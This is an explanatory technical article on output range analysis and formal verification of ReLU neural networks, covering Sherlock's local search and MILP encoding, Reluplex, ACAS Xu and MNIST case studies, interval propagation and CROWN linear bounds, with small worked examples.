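# Output range analysis and data-driven robustness checking for deep neural networks: what they guarantee and where they fall short

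## What it means to bound a network's outputs

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns numbers, such as a command to a motor or a score for each possible label. Engineers usually judge a trained network by running it on inputs whose right answers they know and counting the mistakes. In output range analysis, the analyst picks a whole region of inputs, normally an infinite set, and computes an interval that contains every output the network can produce from that region. If the interval lies within safe limits, so does every output from the region, including those for inputs nobody has tried.

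Researchers turned to such guarantees because a network that performs well on average can still fail on individual inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes how a change that people can't notice in an image can change the label a network assigns. Data-driven methods use known examples either to choose which input regions to verify, as the tool DeepSafe does, or to estimate the outputs over a region statistically, with a stated margin of error instead of a proof.

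### Networks made of linear pieces

A feedforward network passes values through its layers in one direction, from input to output. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as constants. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(z, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A hidden ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns the values z of the previous layer into ReLU(Wz + b).

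Every step in the network is affine (linear plus a constant) except the ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0. An activation pattern lists whether each neuron is on (its sum is at least 0) or off. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs 0, so the whole network reduces to one affine formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Dutta, Jha and colleagues show this in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) by working through the layers one at a time and writing each on-or-off condition as a linear inequality on the inputs. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into polyhedra and follows one affine formula in each, with no jumps where they meet. Such networks are called piecewise linear. The class also includes networks with convolutional layers and max-pooling, which are standard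 in image classifiers. It excludes networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues note in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019).

### What testing leaves open

Three neurons are enough to show why tests cannot settle what happens on a continuous region. For a single input x, take the combination

ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − h) + ReLU(x − a − 2h).

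A ReLU network can compute a spike that equals 0 up to x = a, rises to h at x = a + h, falls back to 0 at x = a + 2h and stays at 0 after that. Multiplying this function by 1000/h makes the spike 1000 high, however narrow it is. Such a spike can fit between any two test points, so a network can pass a million tests on the interval from 0 to 1 and still output 1000 somewhere between them. Nobody trains a network to produce such spikes, but the tests alone do not rule them out. A tester who knew how steeply the output can rise could bound it between test points, but a limit on steepness is itself a claim about every input in the region and needs its own proof.

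Testing a network on a grid of points becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten values per input, the grid has 100,000 points for a network with five inputs, which is manageable, but 10^784 points for a network that reads a 784-pixel image. A single point that violates a safety claim is still enough to refute it.

### Regions, ranges and specifications

The input region is the set of inputs a check covers. It may be a box, which gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit, a more general polyhedron, or a ball containing every point within a distance ε of a chosen point. Many papers measure that distance by the largest change in any one input variable, which makes the ball a box. The output range is the smallest interval that contains every value an output takes over the region, so its ends are the output's true minimum and maximum.

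Finding a network's exact minimum and maximum outputs can take a lot of computation, so Dutta and colleagues allow a tolerance δ. The task is to find an interval [ℓ, u] that contains every output, with u at most δ above the true maximum and ℓ at most δ below the true minimum. Their tool Sherlock does this by combining local search with integer programming.

A network's output range becomes useful once someone specifies what the outputs should be. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) formulates a specification as the claim that if the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this claim or find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It may return "holds", "violated" or, for many verifiers, "unknown".

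Dutta and colleagues give the example of a neural network controller that could command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits. Here the region is the set of sensor readings the designers expect, the output is the throttle command, and the specification holds if both ends of the command's range lie within the rated limits.

A classifier computes a score for each label and usually picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the expected label's score minus a rival's, and the network gives the expected label throughout a region if the margin over every rival stays positive there. Computing a separate range for each score and checking whether the ranges overlap loses information about how the scores vary together. For example, if one score is x + 1 and its rival is x, with x between 0 and 5, the ranges [1, 6] and [0, 5] overlap heavily, but the margin is 1 at every point. Dutta and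 colleagues use separate ranges to test whether a label is possible, and they state the test as an "if and only if". Separate ranges can rule a label out, but an overlap doesn't show that the label ever gets the highest score, so the test is correct in only one direction.

The remedy is to bound the difference itself. Bunel and colleagues add a final layer that computes this difference as the network's single output. If the minimum of that output is positive, the specification holds by that margin. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

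### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose the output y is a command with a safety limit of 2.5. The specification is then that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the square. The two neurons have four activation patterns, and the square's diagonals divide it into four quarters, one for each pattern.

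| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Part of the square | Formula for y | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right-hand quarter | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| on | off | upper quarter | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| off | on | lower quarter | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| off | off | left-hand quarter | 0 | 0 |

With both neurons on, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. With only one on, y is the sum or difference of two numbers between -1 and 1, so it is again at most 2. With both off, y is 0. The exact output range is therefore [0, 2], and its maximum is 0.5 below the limit of 2.5.

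The output reaches 2 along the whole right-hand edge of the square, where x1 = 1 and y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2), and nowhere else. A tester who draws random points from the square will practically never land on that edge, so the highest sampled output will fall a little short of the true maximum. Because sampling can never overestimate a maximum and often underestimates it, the network's output may exceed a safety limit based on samples.

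### Sound, complete, precise, and over how much

A verifier is sound if every specification it declares proved is true. A computed range is sound if it contains every possible output. In the example, [0, 3] is sound and [0, 1.9] is not. The interval [0, 3] is an over-approximation because it contains all the reachable outputs and some values that no input produces. Precision is how close a computed bound is to the true extreme value, and here the upper bound is too high by 1. The interval therefore cannot prove that outputs stay within the limit of 2.5, because it does not rule out outputs between 2.5 and 3. An analyst with only this interval would have to answer "unknown", even though the specification is true.

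A complete verifier avoids that outcome. Given enough time, it proves every true specification and refutes every false one. "Enough time" may mean years.

Coverage is the share of relevant inputs for which we have a guarantee. It is independent of the other qualities. If a sound and complete verifier proves y ≤ 2.5 only on the right-hand half of the square, and all inputs in the square are equally relevant, coverage is one half. A classifier with proofs for tiny boxes around each of a hundred images may have almost no coverage.

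Anyone who reads the papers side by side will find these words in other senses:

- Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true specification. By that definition a plain search for counterexamples is complete, provided it answers "true" whenever it finds none, although it may miss a counterexample and so is not sound.
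- Liu and colleagues begin with much the same definition of completeness and later give a stricter one, under which the verifier must never answer "unknown" and every "violated" must be correct.
- Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" for methods that can only refute specifications. Such a method need never make a false statement.
- For Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, soundness covers both verdicts, so a false counterexample would break it as well as a false proof.
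- "Coverage" in software testing usually measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the program. Huang and colleagues review several such measures for networks, among them the share of neurons that the tests switch on. A high figure there proves nothing about untested inputs.

### Why exact answers can cost so much

The method used in the table works for any ReLU network in principle. Within one activation pattern the network is linear, and finding the largest value of a linear formula over a polyhedron is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But a network can have too many patterns to check. Each neuron is either active or inactive, so n neurons give up to 2^n patterns. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90.

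In practice, good methods skip most of the patterns, but probably no method is fast in every case. Deciding whether some input in the region produces an output with a stated property, such as being above the limit, is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check, and that every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way translates into this one. Nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

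To argue that exact bounds on a network's outputs are hard to compute, Katz and colleagues encoded the 3-SAT problem as a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If true is 1 and false is 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "p or q or r" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values over all the clauses. When the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, the sum can reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution, so finding the exact maximum over those inputs would solve the 3-SAT problem.

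However, a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the original proof handles these incorrectly. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, it adds the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with ε a small number, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the expression equals 0, which is allowed. Requiring the value to be exactly ε would leave only 0 and 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found fault with this step and with the 2017 proof's use of a violating input as the quick-to-check evidence, since the proof doesn't show that the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. They repaired both steps. Their version uses the activation pattern as evidence, because a linear program can then check whether a violating input with that pattern exists.

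Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is just as hard in the worst case for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from these neurons switching between active and inactive.

A network typically has fewer activation patterns than the worst case allows, because many patterns have contradictory conditions and never occur. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of patterns is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Its experiments showed similar behaviour during training. For 300 neurons and five inputs, this gives 300^5, or about 2.4 × 10^12, which is still a great many linear programs but far fewer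 than the worst case of 2^300, or about 10^90. For an image with 784 pixels, the same formula gives a number far above 2^300, so it doesn't improve on the worst case.

Verification tools can solve even networks designed to be difficult. The annual verification contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the tools solved every one.

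### ACAS Xu and MNIST

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of two test subjects that recur throughout the literature. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worry for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network serves one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the margin has to be negative, whereas in an ordinary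 classifier it has to be positive. Testers of an earlier version of the system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to exclude faults in continuous networks. They wrote ten properties to prove instead. Under one of them, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, and that 139 hold and 47 have counterexamples.

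MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels and labelled with the correct digit. A network that classifies them has 784 inputs and ten output scores. A typical specification takes one image, lets every pixel change by at most ε, and requires the correct digit to score higher than the other nine throughout the resulting box. MNIST is a small problem by the standards of image recognition, but its input regions are harder to specify than those of ACAS Xu. An aircraft engineer can describe a region in physical terms, such as all encounters beyond a certain distance, but nobody can describe in a similar way which points of a 784-dimensional cube are pictures of a seven, and most of the cube looks like noise. The regions therefore have to start from labelled examples.

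## Finding the exact range with local search and integer programming

Solving one linear program per activation pattern would give a ReLU network's exact maximum, but there are usually too many patterns for this to be practical. Sherlock, the tool that Dutta and colleagues presented in 2017, alternates between a fast local search and a slower global search. The local search starts from some input and moves to inputs with higher outputs. The global search then checks the whole input region for an input whose output exceeds the best value so far by at least δ, the chosen tolerance. If it finds one, the local search resumes from there. If no such input exists, Sherlock returns the best value plus δ as the upper end of the range. Minimizing instead of maximizing gives the lower end.

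### Climbing inside one activation region

Sherlock picks a starting input, runs the network on it and records which neurons are active. The output has the same gradient (its rate of change in each input variable) throughout the polyhedron of inputs that share this pattern. Sherlock computes the gradient by multiplying the layers' weight matrices together, with the row of every inactive neuron replaced by zeros. This takes little more computation than running the network. Sherlock then solves a linear program to find the input with the highest output in the part of the polyhedron that lies inside the input region.

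That point is normally on the polyhedron's boundary, where another activation pattern begins. In the 2018 published version of *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues shift the point slightly at random so that the next step uses the neighbouring pattern's gradient. The climb ends when a step gains too little or becomes too short, or after a preset number of steps.

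In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1, suppose the local search starts at (0.5, 0.2). There x1 + x2 = 0.7 and x1 − x2 = 0.3, so both neurons are on and y = 1.0. Where both neurons are on, y = 2·x1, so the gradient is (2, 0) and the linear program raises x1 to 1. This increases y to 2, and further steps do not improve it.

Local search fails from a worse starting point, such as (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there, so y and its gradient are both zero. The search stops immediately and returns 0, although the true maximum is 2.

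### Four inequalities for each neuron

The global search has to cover every activation pattern at once. For this, Dutta and colleagues write the network as a mixed integer linear program, or MILP, which is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Consider a hidden neuron whose weighted sum is a and whose output is z. Sherlock adds a variable t that must be 0 or 1, chooses a large constant M, and imposes four constraints:

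- z ≥ a
- z ≤ a + M·t
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ M·(1 − t)

If t = 0, then z ≥ a and z ≤ a, so z = a. Since z ≥ 0, this requires a ≥ 0, and the neuron is on. If t = 1, then z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, so z = 0. Since z ≥ a, this requires a ≤ 0, and the neuron is off. A value of 1 therefore marks an inactive neuron, though Liu and colleagues use the opposite convention. This standard optimisation technique is called the big-M encoding.

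Sherlock adds the inequalities that define the input region, the linear formula for the output y, and the constraint that y be at least v + δ, where v is the largest output found so far. Any solution contains an input whose output exceeds v by at least δ. If the program has no solution, no such input exists. The program has no objective to maximise, so the solver can stop at the first solution.

The encoding is exact only if M is at least as large as both the largest possible output of any neuron and the absolute value of the most negative sum. The second requirement arises because the constraint z ≤ a + M·t becomes a ≥ −M when a neuron is off. The 2017 paper treats M as a stand-in for infinity, and in 2018 Dutta and colleagues gave only the first requirement. Liu and colleagues give both and warn that a smaller M can cause errors. In the two-neuron example, both sums run from −2 to 2, so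 M = 2 is enough. With M = 0.5, the constraints would exclude every input for which |x1| + |x2| exceeds 0.5, and the solver would wrongly report that y cannot reach 1.5. The 2018 version of Sherlock sets M by interval analysis, which carries upper and lower limits forward through the layers.

Setting M too large doesn't make the answer wrong, but it slows the solver. Gurobi, the commercial solver that Sherlock uses, begins by letting each t take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is never below the true one and is often far above it. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed maximum is 1 + M, which is 3 for M = 2 and 1,001 for M = 1,000. If the relaxed maximum is below the target, the solver can rule out the target immediately. Otherwise, it splits the problem into the cases t = 0 and t = 1 for one neuron and repeats the calculation in each.

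Suppose the target is 2.001 and M is 2. Switching the first neuron off lowers the relaxed maximum to 2, so the solver discards that case. Switching it on leaves the relaxed maximum at 3, so the solver splits again on the second neuron and gets a maximum of 2 in both cases. This saves nothing here, because the solver has solved five linear programs to rule out four patterns. In a large network, though, discarding one case early can eliminate millions of patterns.

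### Why the result is within δ of the true maximum

Let u* be the true maximum over the input region. It exists because the network's function is continuous and the region is closed and bounded. Dutta and colleagues prove that Sherlock always stops, and that the upper bound u it returns satisfies

u* ≤ u ≤ u* + δ.

The algorithm terminates because each successful global search raises the best value by at least δ, and the local search never lowers it. No output exceeds u*, so if the first value was v0, the global search can succeed at most (u* − v0)/δ times before it fails.

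When the solver shows that no input reaches v + δ, it follows that u* < v + δ. The best value v is the output of an actual input, so v ≤ u*. Sherlock returns u = v + δ, which therefore exceeds u* by at most δ.

The 2017 paper mistakenly requires the global search only to match or beat the current output, rather than improve on it by at least δ. The improvements could then shrink towards zero, and the procedure might never end. The MILP in the same paper already uses the higher threshold, and the 2018 version corrects the error.

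The local search affects only the running time. Soundness depends only on the solver's final result that no input gives an output beyond the bound, and that result must be free of rounding errors.

In the two-neuron example with δ = 0.001, the climb from (0.5, 0.2) reaches 2. The solver then finds no input with an output of 2.001 or more, so u = 2.001. The descent from the same starting point leads to (0, 0), where y = 0. No output can be as low as −0.001, so the computed range is [−0.001, 2.001]. The exact range is [0, 2], and the safety limit of 2.5 holds. If Sherlock had started at (−0.5, 0), the solver would have found an input with an output of at least 0.001, perhaps (0.3, 0.1) with an output of 0.6. One more climb would then have reached 2.

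An engineer who only needs to check the limit of 2.5 can skip most of this. Liu and colleagues point out that a single global search can determine whether any input produces an output above a fixed limit. Computing the whole range is worthwhile when the limit is not known in advance, or when the engineer wants to know how much margin remains.

If the user stops Sherlock before the solver returns its final "no", the best value so far is only a lower bound on the maximum, just as in random testing. Huang and colleagues distinguish methods with an "anytime" guarantee, which keep a lower and an upper bound on the true value and tighten both as they run. Sherlock reports no upper bound while it runs.

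### What Sherlock could solve in 2017

Dutta and colleagues first tried Sherlock on networks with random weights between −1 and 1 and inputs in the same interval. They generated 100 networks for each of 14 settings, varying the number of inputs, the number and size of the layers, and the share of weights that were not zero. Each tool had 20 minutes per network on a 23-core workstation. The comparison tool was Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, which extends a standard linear programming algorithm to handle ReLUs. A selection of the settings shows the pattern:

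| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Non-zero weights | Sherlock solved | Reluplex solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 4 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 53 |
| 5 | 80 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 80 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 80 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 250 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 250 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 250 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Across all 14 settings, Sherlock solved 953 of the 1,400 networks and Reluplex solved 337. Density, the share of non-zero weights, mattered as much as size. With 250 neurons, raising density from 5% to 20% cut Sherlock's successes from 99 to 8, and at 50% neither tool solved any networks. Sherlock needed far fewer rounds than the theoretical limit. It averaged fewer than five in 11 of the 13 settings where it solved any networks, although one network took 407 rounds.

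Trained networks with few inputs were much easier to analyze. Dutta and colleagues trained six networks to imitate known functions of two variables and computed their output ranges with both inputs between −1 and 1. The four smallest, with 100 to 500 neurons in one hidden layer, took between 2 and 18 seconds. A network with 1,000 neurons took 8 minutes, and one with six layers of 250 neurons took just under 10. The small number of inputs is a likely reason Sherlock could handle 1,500 neurons here when it could not handle 250 before. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, which is only a rough guide, gives about 2 million activation patterns for 1,500 neurons and two inputs, and about 10^24 for 250 neurons and ten inputs.

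In the most practical test, Dutta and colleagues trained a network to control a system with three state variables, governed by ẋ = z³ − y, ẏ = z and ż = u, where u is the control command. The network had two hidden layers, with 300 and 200 neurons, and learned to copy the commands of a model predictive controller, an algorithm that chooses each command by simulating the system a short time ahead. For states with every variable between −0.5 and 0.5, Sherlock computed the range [−2.68772, 3.00263] for the network's command.

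The upper end of this range is the tolerance, δ = 0.001, above a command that the network actually issues, so the true maximum lies between 3.00163 and 3.00263. The network would therefore stay within a rated motor limit of 3.01 but exceed a limit of 3, and Sherlock would have an input that proves the violation. Only a limit between 3.00163 and 3.00263 would remain undecided. The range does not show whether the commands steer the system to where it should go, which also depends on how the system responds.

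### An uneven comparison with Reluplex

Sherlock's wide lead in the figures above doesn't establish that its method is better, because Reluplex wasn't designed to compute ranges. Reluplex answers yes-or-no questions about a specification, so Dutta and colleagues had to run it repeatedly to obtain a range, halving the interval in which each end could lie. Narrowing an interval of width 10 to within 0.01, the tolerance used for Reluplex, takes about ten queries for each end. Sherlock's tighter tolerance of 0.001 would have required three or four more per end.

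Software errors distorted the result further. Many Reluplex runs ended early with a solver error, and the published counts combine these with runs that exceeded the time limit. On the networks with 80 neurons and 5% non-zero weights, Sherlock took a hundredth of a second on average, while Reluplex solved only three of the hundred, each in under two seconds. Reluplex is unlikely to have reached the 20-minute limit on networks this easy, so errors probably account for most of its failures there. Reluplex also solved ten networks that Sherlock did not, eight of them with 80 neurons and 50% non-zero weights.

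In 2018, Dutta and colleagues dropped the halving scheme and used Reluplex only to check the ranges Sherlock had already found. Reluplex confirmed 6 of the 16 and stopped with an internal error on the other 10.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite order when they ran their own simple versions of many verifiers on an ACAS Xu network, with three of the five inputs fixed to make the problem easier. Their version of Reluplex proved the property in 49 minutes. Their version of NSVerify, which solves the same kind of MILP as Sherlock's global search, had no answer after 24 hours. They favoured readable code over fast code, so this result does not rank the original tools either, but it suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the network and the implementation.

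*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports an average time of about 5 seconds on six networks modelled on those of Dutta and colleagues, 36 times faster than Sherlock. The comparison uses retrained networks and Sherlock's published times. The average speedup depends mostly on two networks, which account for 97% of Sherlock's total time. Two of the others took Sherlock less than 3 seconds. The comparison also lists a 23-core workstation for Sherlock, but Dutta and colleagues state that they ran the original six networks on a three-core laptop.

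### Ten separate ranges for one handwritten five

Dutta and colleagues also applied Sherlock to an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. The local search alone found failures by changing selected pixels so that the classifier labeled a previously correctly classified 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2. Proving that no such change exists also requires the global search.

For the proof they took an image of a 5 and let the pixels in a block of 5 × 10 at the top left vary while the rest stayed fixed. Sherlock computed a separate range for each digit's score:

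| Digit | Range of the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.763 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.365 to 5.71 |
| 5 | 9.62 to 13.4 |
| 6 | 1.24 to 2.25 |
| 7 | 0.016 to 0.592 |
| 8 | 2.31 to 3.5 |
| 9 | 3.39 to 5.3 |

The score for 5 never falls below 9.62, and no other digit's score rises above 5.71, so the network classifies the image as a 5 under every permitted change, by a margin of at least 3.91. The proof is valid, but it covers only 50 pixels of one image, in a corner where pictures of digits are mostly blank, and the paper does not state how far each pixel could change.

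Under the paper's general rule, a label is possible "if and only if" the box formed by the separate ranges contains a point where that label scores highest. The "if" part is wrong, because the box also contains combinations of scores that no input produces.

The two-neuron example can be turned into a small classifier that exposes the problem. Let the expected label have the score

A = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5,

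and let a rival have the score B = ReLU(x1 + x2). Over the square, A ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and B from 0 to 2. The box contains the point A = 0.5, B = 2, at which the rival wins easily, so the paper's rule would declare the rival label possible. But B appears inside A, and the margin is

A − B = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5,

which is never below 0.5. The rival never wins.

Sherlock can find this out if the analyst makes the margin the network's output. The margin is a linear combination of scores, so the four inequalities for each neuron stay the same and only the last formula changes. With δ = 0.001, the computed minimum is at least 0.499, which proves the label. Any remaining imprecision comes from δ rather than from overlapping ranges. This approach also takes less work. For a classifier with ten labels, it requires nine minimisations, one for each margin, instead of the ten minimisations and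 ten maximisations needed to compute each score's range separately. Ranges computed separately also prove the label when they do not overlap, as with the handwritten 5.

The developers later built the same idea into the tool, and *Sherlock*, by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, describes how to bound any chosen set of linear expressions in the outputs. These bounds define a polyhedron of possible outputs, whose faces point in directions that the user selects in advance. The box of separate ranges is the special case with one expression per output. Well-chosen expressions exclude many of the impossible combinations that the box contains.

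### Later versions and what replaced them

The 2018 version tested whether the local search was worth having. A MILP solver can also maximise the output directly, in one long run, so Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with that simpler method on 16 networks. Some imitated known functions, and others joined a controller to a model of the system it steers, repeated over several time steps. They loosened the tolerance to 0.05. On a single processor core, the times included these:

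| Neurons | Sherlock | One long MILP run |
|---|---|---|
| 778 | 12.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 1,527 | 56 seconds | 2 minutes 11 seconds |
| 3,057 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 15 hours 1 minute |
| 3,822 | 5 hours 57 minutes | time limit reached |
| 6,845 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | time limit reached |

The local search slowed the solver down on most of the small networks but helped on all six with more than 1,000 neurons. When the search finds a high output early, the solver can discard every case whose relaxed maximum is lower. The largest network took far less time than the two before it in the table, because the first local search happened to reach the true maximum and the first relaxed linear program was tight enough to confirm it.

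Dutta and colleagues also explained how to handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, by replacing the curve with several straight pieces and adding an error band around each. The resulting range is sound but not exact. Their software, however, accepted only ReLU networks.

From 2019, work on Sherlock turned towards controllers. An output range gives a controller's possible commands but doesn't show which command goes with which state. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) therefore approximates the network by a polynomial in the state variables and bounds the error. In a friendly competition described in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), this version of Sherlock took 41 seconds to prove that a controller with layers of 300 and 200 neurons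 brings its system into a target region.

Other researchers kept the exact encoding for computing ranges and proving specifications, but tried to reduce the solver's work. Liu and colleagues explain that MIPVerify replaces the single constant M with separate upper and lower limits for each neuron. These limits tighten the relaxed linear program, and a neuron whose sum cannot change sign needs no binary variable. If the two-neuron example covered only x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.4 to 0.4, both sums would stay positive and one linear program would give the answer. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals before solving the MILP, which is faster but somewhat less precise.

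By contrast, SobolBox (Das, 2026) spreads sample points evenly over the input region and improves the best ones by local search. It resembles Sherlock without the global search. It can find violations, and Das reports results for ACAS Xu, but its estimate of a maximum may be too low.

The 2023 survey *When to Trust AI* listed exact encodings for general-purpose solvers among the early complete methods and cited their exponential worst-case complexity as a limitation. Newer complete verifiers still divide the problem into cases, but many replace the general MILP solver with bounding routines written for neural networks, which need much less computation per case.

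## Faster bounds that may be too wide

Sherlock's global search has to account for every activation pattern. Other methods avoid this by giving up exactness. They pass a simple shape, such as a box, through the network layer by layer, enlarging it as needed so that it still contains every value the network can produce. The final shape over-approximates the output range. The simplest of these methods computes it in about the time it takes to run the network twice.

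An over-approximation can prove a specification but can rarely refute one. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 2, so a limit of 2.5 holds and a limit of 1.5 does not. An upper bound of 3 cannot show which of the two holds. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore draws no conclusion from a failed bound. The exception is a range that lies entirely beyond the limit. For another network, a sound range of [2.6, 3] would show that every input violates a limit of 2.5.

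### Interval propagation

Interval propagation uses a box with one interval per neuron. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes each box by its centre c and its half-widths r. A layer with weights W and bias b turns this box into one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

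In the two-neuron example, both sums range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and the computed range is [0, 4]. But the output can't reach 4, because the first neuron outputs 2 only if x2 = 1 and the second only if x2 = −1. The box doesn't capture that both neurons depend on the same x2, a limitation called the dependency problem.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues illustrate how interval bounds can be too wide, using a network that turns the distance x and angle y of an approaching aircraft into a steering angle. With x from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5, one hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, which lies in [11, 27], and the other computes x + y, which lies in [5, 11]. The output is the first minus the second, and subtracting their intervals gives [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the steering angle never exceeds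 20. The difference simplifies to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16].

The tool ReluVal finds the exact range here because it stores a lower and an upper formula for each neuron, written in terms of the inputs, so terms can cancel. This works as long as every neuron is always on or always off in the region. When a neuron is undecided, meaning its sum can be negative or positive, ReluVal generally replaces the lower formula with 0 and the upper formula with the neuron's largest possible value. Both neurons in the two-neuron example are undecided, so ReluVal's first pass also gives [0, 4].

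On a smaller region, with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.4 to 0.4, both neurons are always on. ReluVal's formulas add up to 2·x1 and give the exact range [1, 2]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [0.2, 2.8], so it can't prove that the output stays within the limit of 2.5, even though the network is linear on this region.

Wang and colleagues report that symbolic formulas reduced the overestimate by about 86% compared with plain intervals. Combined with repeated splitting of the input region, the formulas made ReluVal 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average on the ACAS Xu networks. The speedup ranged from almost nothing to a factor of more than 24,000, depending on the property.

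### Two lines around each undecided neuron

Replacing an undecided neuron with constants discards its connection to the inputs. Linear bounds preserve that connection by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is a·z, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. It never rises above the ReLU, because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

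Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built the method CROWN on such lines. To bound an output from above, CROWN works backwards:

1. It writes the output as a linear formula in the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each undecided neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
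3. It substitutes the formulas for the sums, which depend on the layer before, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain.
4. It sets each input to whichever end of its interval makes the final formula largest.

Swapping the lines gives the lower bound. CROWN first computes l and u for every hidden neuron by the same procedure, so for m layers of n neurons its running time grows in proportion to m²n³. This is far slower than interval propagation but avoids the exponential growth of exact methods.

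In the two-neuron example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. The two lines add up to

(x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2,

which is at most 3. The x2 terms cancel, so the contradiction that widened the interval bound has gone. The remaining excess comes from the gap between line and ReLU. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both sums equal 1, but each upper line gives 1.5.

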